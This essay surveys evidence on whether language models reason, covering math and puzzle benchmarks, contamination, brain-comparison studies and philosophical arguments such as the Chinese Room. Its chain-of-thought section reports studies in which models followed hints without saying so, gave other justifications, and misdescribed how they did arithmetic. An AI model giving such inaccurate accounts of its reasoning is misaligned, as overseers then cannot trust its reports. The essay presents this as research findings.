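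Every Tier 4 problem has an answer its author already knew. Open problems are a harder test. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. The problem is how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, while arranging them as two equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős thought he knew essentially the best arrangement for large numbers of points, but the model found a better one. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the same standard.

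That essay also gives reasons for caution. People had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. A mathematician later got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could already use, so the discovery may not show that the unreleased model was much better. OpenAI had also probably tried many of Erdős's problems. A model that can solve only one open problem in 200 should still solve about three out of 600, and if an announcement mentions only the successes, readers can't tell how rare they are.

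A new benchmark deals with this by fixing the list of problems in advance and counting failures as well as successes. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the 68 problems, all significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Models have a fixed budget to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

OpenAI has since claimed much more, including a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carried a million-dollar prize. In October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI said the others could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to check them. The Erdős result alone shows that a language model can sometimes produce a correct proof that nobody had written down.

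### Unfamiliar games and research projects

ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to everyday problem solving. The model plays two-dimensional puzzle games without being told the rules, so it has to work out from its own moves what the goal is and how to reach it. Earlier versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", according to the *Leaderboard* of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test. This version requires players to adapt as they go. People can solve all the games, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored under 1%.

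On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% in a second setup, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). The setups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In the first, ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

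OpenAI had already found that memory makes a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that OpenAI changed for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed old material to make room for new. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

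The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, because all of them can use the same harness, but the 99.9% figure better shows what Astra can do when it has a good memory. A person playing the game also remembers why she made her earlier moves, so the setup that produced the 99.9% isn't obviously unfair.

AI agents have done less well at whole research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and both models are older than Astra. Still, research of this kind requires judgements about which result is interesting and which experiment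 would be convincing, and no program can check those the way Lean checks a proof.

### Where the gains came from

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much of the models' performance comes from size and how much from other factors. But a few comparisons change mainly one factor at a time, and three of them use AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students.

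| Comparison | Main change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, AIME | larger model | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero before and after training, AIME | reinforcement learning | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| One answer from R1-Zero and the commonest of 64, AIME | more attempts | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | more compute per answer | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, ARC-AGI-3 | better memory | 62.7% | 99.9% |

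Size clearly helped, but o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length, scored 87.3% on the same competition, according to results OpenAI published in February 2025 when it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. The effects of reinforcement learning and thinking time are hard to separate, because R1-Zero learned to write much longer answers during training. Tools are another source of gains. For example, Epoch lets models run Python programs while they work on FrontierMath.

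Larger models don't always do better, even when all the models have to answer immediately. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models this way on short pattern puzzles. Larger models generally did better within the Llama family, but a Qwen model with 72 billion weights scored 54.0%, while one with 32 billion scored 74.5% and the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 scored 82.0%.

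The recent gains in mathematics therefore support a broad version of the scaling hypothesis, in which several uses of compute improve performance, more strongly than a narrow version, in which training a larger network on more text is enough. The gains also depend on answers that a computer can check, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Fields without such answers may improve more slowly.

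### School problems with the details changed

Some researchers doubted that high scores reflected reasoning. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 school problems from OpenAI's 2021 benchmark and wrote 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. A model that understands a problem should do equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, although GPT-4o's average hardly changed.

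Each model's score also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Chance alone could account for much of this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of four points, so it would usually fall between 72% and 88%.

Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Irrelevant details like this lowered scores by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, lost 17.5 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models were copying reasoning steps from their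 training data.

Children make similar mistakes. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Most combined the numbers to get an answer. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there to be used, and a model trained on school problems could easily learn the same thing. So both can follow a pattern without thinking about what the question means, but the pupils can obviously reason in other situations.

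Later systems have answered part of the objection, because a model that could only repeat the steps of familiar problems with new numbers could not have found a better arrangement of Erdős's points. But research problems seldom contain deliberate distractions, so success on them doesn't show that a model would ignore irrelevant details like the small kiwis.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Apple researchers published a second study, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. It tested models with long chains of thought on four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

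Models that reasoned at length did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the easiest puzzles they did no better and sometimes worse. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed completely. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the failure.

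Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move and could run out of space. At about ten tokens per move, ten disks take roughly 10,000 tokens, but 13 disks take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. Failures with 13 or more disks are therefore uninformative. The space limit is a weaker explanation for failures with eight to ten disks.

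Lawsen's other main objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The study counted these cases as failures, so a model that recognised that the task was impossible would have scored zero. Lawsen also asked several models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks by writing a program instead of listing the moves, and their programs were correct.

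The scoring was strict too. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36% of the time, so a small error rate can cause a complete collapse in scores. But one result suggests that familiarity also mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong within five moves on a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves but is far less common on the internet.

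Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that models can carry out very long solutions. They gave each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi to a separate run of a small model and used voting to remove mistakes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The researchers supplied the method and divided up the work, so this answers the objection about long procedures but not the one about unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of unfamiliar puzzles. Among models given the same kind of limited memory, the best score on it rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

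### Benchmarks that leak

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence, mainly because models have often seen the questions. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which leading models reached nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026 after finding that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test partly built from private code, leading models scored only about 23% when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of this difference is because the newer problems are harder.

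OpenAI also checked 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some of the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers a model's score. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. A model at 80% could therefore be a better programmer than its score suggests, or it could have passed some faulty tests only because it remembered the expected solutions.

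Memorisation can be hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method of detecting contamination (test material in the training data) that works reliably in all settings.

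On the Arena leaderboard, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly ranking, put Gemini 4 Carbon first at the end of November with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, but noted that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than tested ability. Landgrebe and Smith add that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. If chance typically shifts a score by five points, the best of 25 equally good versions will look about ten points better than it is.

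Contamination can't explain every result. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, but Claude Fable 5, which scored 88%, is Anthropic's model. No training text contained a disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that models can't cope with sequences absent from their training data, citing *The Illusion of Thinking*. That paper's Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a weak example because many textbooks explain it, and the Erdős result is evidence against the general form of the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended situations they have in mind. The rejected research projects are more relevant to that narrower claim than the proofs are.

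### Predicting a brain's activity from a model's

None of these tests shows whether models reach their answers as people do. One way to study that is to compare activity inside a model with activity in a brain. Researchers record people's brain activity while those people read sentences, for instance with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen. They give the same sentences to a language model and record its activations. They then fit a formula that predicts the signal at each point in the brain as a weighted sum of the activations, and test it on sentences they didn't use for fitting. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes Brain-Score, a platform that ranks models by how well they predict neural responses.

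Meta's recent TRIBE v2 combines features from three existing AI models, for text, sound and video. It was trained to predict brain activity using more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people. The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that, on the cleanest data, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response. That corresponds to about 16% of the variation. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* reports that a typical person's own scan had half that correlation with the group average.

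The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because a single scan contains a lot of noise from heartbeats, head movements and the scanner. If only 4% of the variation in one person's scan comes from the response that everyone shares, the scan will have a correlation of just 0.2 with that response. A model without this noise can have a higher correlation while still missing most of what the brain is doing.

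A high score for predicting brain activity from a model's activations shows that the activations contain information about what the brain is responding to, but not that the model and the brain process that information in the same way. For example, a calculator that starts with a rough guess when dividing 952 by 7 gets the same answer as a pupil who uses very different steps. Its output could therefore predict any activity in her brain that depends on the size of her answer.

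Researchers at York University in Toronto showed 1,320 images to vision models and compared the models' features with recordings from neurons in primate brains. The features predicted the neurons' activity fairly well, but the neurons' activity predicted many of the features poorly, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*. This would happen if a model had some features that match the brain and many that don't, because a formula that predicts neurons from features can ignore those that don't match.

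The recordings covered only a sample of neurons, so the missing features might exist elsewhere in the brain. To check this, the researchers compared recordings from one brain with recordings from another and did not find the same imbalance. The features that matched the brain were also better at predicting how people behave. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that relying on such models could mislead studies of human behaviour.

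Language models raise another problem for using brain scores as evidence about reasoning. The brain regions specialised for language form a network that is largely separate from the one people use for demanding tasks in general. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that people who have lost much of their language through brain damage can still reason logically. It also cites a study that followed language models through training and found that their match with the language network depended mainly on grammar and other formal rules, and less on world knowledge and reasoning. A model can therefore match the language network very well without reasoning like a person.

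### Brain-like parts that don't solve the puzzle

The study by Pinier and colleagues, which newspapers reported widely in October 2026, compared people and models more directly, using the same puzzles for both. Each puzzle shows seven items in one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and the solver has to supply the eighth item, which here is B. The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 people and recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity on their scalps.

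The researchers gave every attention head in the models two scores. For the brain score, they measured how much the average brain signal differed between the two patterns in each of the 28 pairs, then did the same for the head's output. A head scores well if the pairs that differ most in the brain signal also differ most in the head's output. For the causal score, they scrambled the pattern in a puzzle, inserted the output that the head normally produces for intact puzzles, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

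If the models relied mainly on their brain-like heads, the two scores would rise together, but their correlation averaged only 0.017 across the 17 models. The researchers then ranked the heads by different scores, switched them off in that order, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off the same number at random.

| Heads switched off first | Largest extra loss, in points | Share of heads off at that point |
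|---|---|---|
| Highest causal score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the abstract pattern | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like | 12.8 | 24.5% |
| Most attentive to repeated items | 11.2 | 15.5% |
| Most attentive to the odd item out | 0.3 or less | any |

The brain-like heads do contribute something, since switching them off did more harm than switching off random heads in 15 of the 17 models. ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) misses this when it reports that models could still solve the puzzle without their brain-like heads but collapsed without their causal ones.

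The attention heads that focus on the odd item out attend to the B in AAABAAA, where people also tend to look, and this resemblance appeared in every model. Yet switching these heads off usually harmed performance less than switching off random heads, so the models seem to pick out the same item as people without making much use of it. In five of the eight patterns, the odd item is also the answer, so the eye movements can't show whether people look at it because it stands out or because they have solved the puzzle.

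Pinier and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their findings. The brain signal came from electrodes over the front of the scalp and may reflect looking and attention as much as reasoning. Another kind of recording might pick out different attention heads in the models. Some heads may also appear unimportant because others can take over their role. The models had at most 72 billion weights and had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to a model that writes a long chain of thought.

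Other studies have found closer links between brain-likeness and performance. Pinier and colleagues cite one in which training a model to resemble the brain less made it worse at other tasks. Finance.ua reports that researchers at Peking University and Tsinghua University used fMRI scans of people solving logic problems to adjust the internal activity of ten language models, which improved the models' accuracy on such problems by up to 13 points in some experiments. If that holds up, human brain activity contains information that helps a model reason, though the model could be using that information differently from a brain.

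### Whether prediction explains anything

Neuroscientists disagree about how much they can learn from models that predict the brain. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models trained on large amounts of brain data will help explain how brains work, and whether an explanation also has to include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

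The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* compares networks that predict brain activity with Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for a neuron's electrical pulse. The equations predict the shape of the pulse and also explain it, because each part stands for something in the cell, such as sodium rushing in quickly or potassium flowing out more slowly. A network with billions of weights may predict brain activity better without providing such an explanation. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* doubts whether anyone will be able to compress such a network into ideas that a person can reason with, the way we can use Newton's laws to explain why someone on a spinning chair speeds up when they pull in their arms.

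Researchers can study a predictive model in ways they can't study a brain, for instance by switching off any part of it, as Pinier and colleagues did with attention heads. But what they learn applies to the brain only if the model works in the same way, and predicting the brain's responses doesn't establish that. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) likewise treats prediction and understanding as separate goals.

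### Whether a chain of thought shows how a model got its answer

A chain of thought looks like a more convenient record of a model's process because anyone can read it. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If a model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is present, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the models usually gave a different justification for the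 answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough size of the answer, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school, so its explanation did not match the method it had learned to use.

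So the model matched a person's performance and description, but not the process described. (People also give confident but mistaken accounts of why they did something, so an inaccurate explanation doesn't mean that no reasoning took place.)

The same study found real intermediate steps that the model never wrote down. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas, which led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. By the definition used here, this is a small piece of reasoning, because a later step uses the result of an earlier one.

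Chains of thought may be more informative on harder problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a model can easily hide its reasons when the text only justifies an answer it could have reached anyway, but struggles to hide them when it needs the text to work out the answer. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so the models in Anthropic's experiment could do it without writing about it. The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass support this distinction. A model that correctly follows a thousand dependent instructions after several pages of working has probably used the text to store intermediate results, even if some of the surrounding explanation is inaccurate.

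## Whether good answers amount to reasoning

If a future system answered as well as a person on every task, some philosophers would still deny that it reasons or understands what it writes. They are not predicting what the machine will do, so no test of its answers could settle their objection. Other critics predict that a machine without a body, or without living tissue, will fail at something people can do, and tests could prove them wrong.

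### Functionalism and replacing neurons

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not what it is made of. On their view, the belief that it is raining is whatever state results from seeing wet umbrellas and, together with a wish to stay dry, makes someone take a coat. A silicon machine with a state in that role would have the belief. Giving good answers isn't enough to have beliefs, though, because the role includes how inner states affect one another. A functionalist could look inside a machine that answers perfectly, find no states with the right roles, and conclude that it believes nothing.

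A well-known argument for functionalism imagines a surgeon who swaps a person's neurons for silicon chips, one at a time:

1. Each chip responds to every input exactly as the neuron it replaces would.
2. So the person behaves the same, however many neurons the surgeon has replaced.
3. Replacing one neuron can't end her mental life, and it is hard to believe that her mind gradually disappears while her behaviour stays the same.
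4. So a brain made entirely of chips has a mind too.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), collects reasons to doubt premise 1, the weakest premise. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes freely through cell membranes, so the chips would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism. If the chips can't match the neurons exactly, the person's behaviour may change, and we can't conclude anything about her mind. Premise 3 is also doubtful if the question is whether she stays conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will expect hers to fade, and she might not notice.

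Reasoning is an easier case. The pupil can already do long division despite some variation in how her neurons fire, so chips that are only roughly right might be good enough. If she still brings down the 5 and uses the remainder from the step before, she is doing long division, whatever her brain is made of. If the chips are too crude for that, she will make mistakes that anyone can check. So for reasoning, the doubt about premise 1 is a doubt about how well she would perform with the chips.

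### The Chinese Room

The most famous argument that performance isn't enough comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle disputed some researchers' claim that a program from Yale literally understood the stories it answered questions about. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the man didn't eat it, although the story never says so.

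Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and they identify every symbol by its shape alone. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. From this he argues:

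1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. Searle can follow any such rules by hand, so he can do everything that the computer does with Chinese.
3. He still doesn't understand a word of it.
4. The computer has nothing that he lacks.
5. So the computer doesn't understand Chinese either, and no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as thinking machines. He allows that something made of other materials might think too, but it would need causal powers equal to those of the brain, and he thinks running a program doesn't supply them.

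The systems reply to premise 4 is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He adds that if processing symbols were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, because someone could describe digestion as information processing.

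Memorising the rules doesn't settle the matter, because people can carry out a process in their heads without knowing what it is. Suppose the rules carry out long division in numerals that Searle can't read. He would get the right answer without knowing that he had divided anything, but he would still be dividing, because each step would use the remainder from the one before. Under the definition used here, that counts as a small piece of reasoning, provided the same rules also work on new sums. Searle could agree and say that understanding requires something more. The stomach is also a poor comparison, because nobody can use it to answer new questions without first working out the answers themselves.

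Intuitions about a person who has memorised a language model are also hard to trust. To run GPT-3, he would need to memorise 175 billion weights, and at one operation a second he would take about 11,000 years to produce each token. Nobody has experience of what such a system would or wouldn't understand.

According to the robot reply, the program needs a camera and limbs so that its symbols have some connection to the things they stand for. Searle answers that anyone who makes this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some incoming symbols now come from the camera and some outgoing ones move the legs, but he doesn't know that, and the symbols mean no more to him than before.

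Another reply matters more to the argument from the brain, because it assumes step 2 is true. Suppose the program simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firing and not the brain's power to produce understanding. He doesn't identify that power. Someone who already thinks the pattern is what matters will say the pipes do understand, however odd that sounds.

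Searle assumes from the beginning that the machine's answers are perfect, so his argument is about whether giving them counts as understanding. That depends partly on how closely one ties understanding to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that those who reject Searle's link between the two can hold that a program understands without being conscious.

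### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives a better reason not to define intelligence by performance. He imagines programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour where one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.

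The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks earlier. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant only because he copies each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, though the process needn't be human. Martians whose minds worked differently could be as intelligent as people, and so could a machine with its own general methods of learning and solving problems. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine in Block's thought experiment is shown to be unintelligent by its use of language, not its inner workings. Its conversation is limited because it has no information about events after its programmers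 finished, but as Block says, an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island would have the same problem.

Reasoning, as defined here, requires later steps to use the results of earlier ones. Block's machine does not reason by this definition because it looks up each reply in a single search.

No real system could be such a machine. Block uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The programmers can save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might type, instead of every sensible conversation. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the programmers would still need about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. Even with one reply stored on each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, the machine would run out of storage after the judge's fifth remark.

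Block suggests ways to reduce the load, such as limiting the vocabulary to 850 words or simulating an Aunt Bertha who rambles and doesn't always listen, but they don't help enough. Even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, the observable universe would have too few atoms to store the machine's replies after 26 turns. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, which is true if the question is how to define intelligence.

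GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, which is too small for a table of replies to every conversation, so it must work out most of what it writes. It might still do this badly, with shallow tricks that fail on harder questions, and it may have memorised the answers to particular tests. But the wider the range of new problems a system of limited size can solve, the less stored answers can explain its success.

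Someone could repair the behavioural definition by adding that the machine must not need exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block points out that this condition is already about the inner process. He also offers a second counterexample, a computer that calculates the path of every particle in a philosopher's body and so predicts what she will type. In his opinion, the computer is only calculating paths, not doing philosophy. If he is right, a perfect simulation of a brain would give the brain's answers without reasoning, and the argument from physics for step 2 would establish less than its defenders think. But this case is much less clear than the lookup table, because the simulated philosopher's later thoughts depend on her earlier ones and she can deal with problems that nobody has solved for her.

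### Skills, symbols and bodies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s that human intelligence depends on bodily skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her, while an experienced driver responds to the feel of the engine and the road without consulting any rule. Dreyfus thought most everyday intelligence is like this, and that programmers would never capture it in a list of rules.

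Dreyfus's main target was AI built from explicit rules, so part of his objection doesn't apply to trained networks, which learn from examples instead of written rules. But he also doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and needs like theirs, because these determine which similarities between situations matter to a person. This claim about performance looks wrong for mathematics and for the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where models with no body have done well. A kitchen is far more complicated than those games, so Dreyfus could still be right about much of what a cook does.

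In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the separate problem of how symbols get their meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, but will only ever find more words. Harnad proposed that a system has to connect some words directly to things it can recognise through its senses, and can then build others from these. If it can recognise horses and stripes, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise the first zebra it sees.

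Language models no longer learn only from text. Reichert notes in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* that they can process images and video and control robots. The network that Frank and colleagues trained on head-camera recordings from 48 children learned to match words to new photographs, the kind of connection Harnad asked for. Searle would say that a camera only supplies more symbols. Harnad's supporters can answer that if balls regularly cause a system to use the word "ball", and the word helps it pick one up, then the word is about balls.

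Much reasoning doesn't require connecting words to what they refer to. If every blicket is a tove and no tove can swim, then no blicket can swim, and anyone can work that out without knowing what a blicket or a tove is. A system without grounded symbols might likewise reason correctly without knowing what its conclusions are about. In that case, Harnad's objection is about what to call the system's performance. The objection applies to the performance itself when a task requires checking words against the world, such as telling whether a particular animal is a blicket.

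### Biological naturalism

Searle called his view of the mind biological naturalism. He held that mental states are features of the brain and are caused by its biology, roughly as photosynthesis depends on chlorophyll. On this view, a computer model of thinking doesn't think, just as a computer model of photosynthesis doesn't make sugar. Whether a different chemistry could also produce mental states is a question for experiment.

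Seth uses the name for a narrower claim, that only living systems can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. Some of those signals come from inside the body and carry information about things like blood pressure. The brain's guesses about them help keep the body alive, and he thinks they give rise to emotions and the sense of being a self. Each neuron also keeps itself alive by constantly rebuilding its own parts, unlike a car factory, which makes only cars. Seth sees no level at which the brain's software can be separated from its living hardware, so he doubts that a program could reproduce consciousness.

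In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Seth says his own case isn't watertight. His paper claims only that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories, although an interview with him is titled *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* (O'Connor).

Seth's thesis is about consciousness, not reasoning. He defines intelligence as what a system can do, lists reasoning as part of it, and states that his positive arguments apply "to consciousness specifically". He notes that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a storm. But a simulated calculator really does add, as a commenter points out in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*. Seth accepts this for anything that consists of computation. He also accepts that a good enough simulation of intelligence may be the real thing, because intelligence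 is broadly a matter of doing things. The same is true of long division, since a simulated pupil who gets 136 by the same steps as a real pupil has divided 952 by 7.

Two of Seth's points bear on reasoning. If what the brain does depends closely on what it is made of, some forms of intelligence might be impossible to simulate well enough. Seth raises this only as a possibility, and he doesn't name a reasoning task that would be out of reach. He also observes that current AI is weak at some things that seem closely connected with consciousness in people, including learning from little data and judging how reliable one's own thinking is. If a system needed consciousness for these, and consciousness needed life, machines that aren't alive would do them worse. But Seth thinks engineers may be able to build the useful functions another way, without making anything conscious. Both points are about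 performance, so experiments can test them.

### Hinton's case that language models understand

Geoffrey Hinton thinks language models already understand what they read and write. He argues that people who dismiss them as autocomplete haven't thought about what very good autocomplete would require. For example, a reader must have followed the clues in a detective story to predict the next word when the detective is about to name the murderer. Hinton concludes that training a model to predict very well forces it to understand.

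*I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects to this. Its author says he does a lot of "glorified autocomplete" himself in research meetings. If a person can often say something suitable without thinking hard, a model can presumably predict many sentences without understanding them. Hinton can reply that he meant really good prediction, which includes predicting the sentences that do require understanding. But as with Branwen's similar argument, a model's average loss doesn't show whether it predicts that well.

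In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton contrasts his view of reasoning with an older one, in which a mind stores facts as symbolic expressions and applies rules to them. He thinks a mind works with large patterns of activity that interact, and that a language model does the same when it turns each word into a long list of numbers. He compares words to Lego blocks in a thousand dimensions that can change shape to fit their neighbours, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*. In "the bank was steep and muddy", for example, the numbers for "bank" shift towards the river meaning and away from the money meaning. Hinton holds that understanding a sentence consists of finding shapes that fit together, in people as well as in models.

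This makes the systems reply more specific. The man in the room understands nothing, but if his rules were those of a language model, his calculations would adjust the pattern for each word to fit the rest of the story. Searle would call this more symbol manipulation, while Hinton would say that nothing else goes on in a Chinese speaker's head either. Experiments can show whether a model has such patterns and uses them, as when researchers swapped a model's features for Texas with those for California, but not whether understanding involves anything more.

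Hinton goes further and says that the models have subjective experience. At a public event in Toronto in June 2025, he called them "quite close" to people in consciousness. Nick Frosst, his former protégé and a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, put them somewhere between a rock and a tree (Kalvapalle, 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*). The argument from prediction does not support Hinton's claim about experience, because a system could need to follow a plot to predict its ending without feeling anything.

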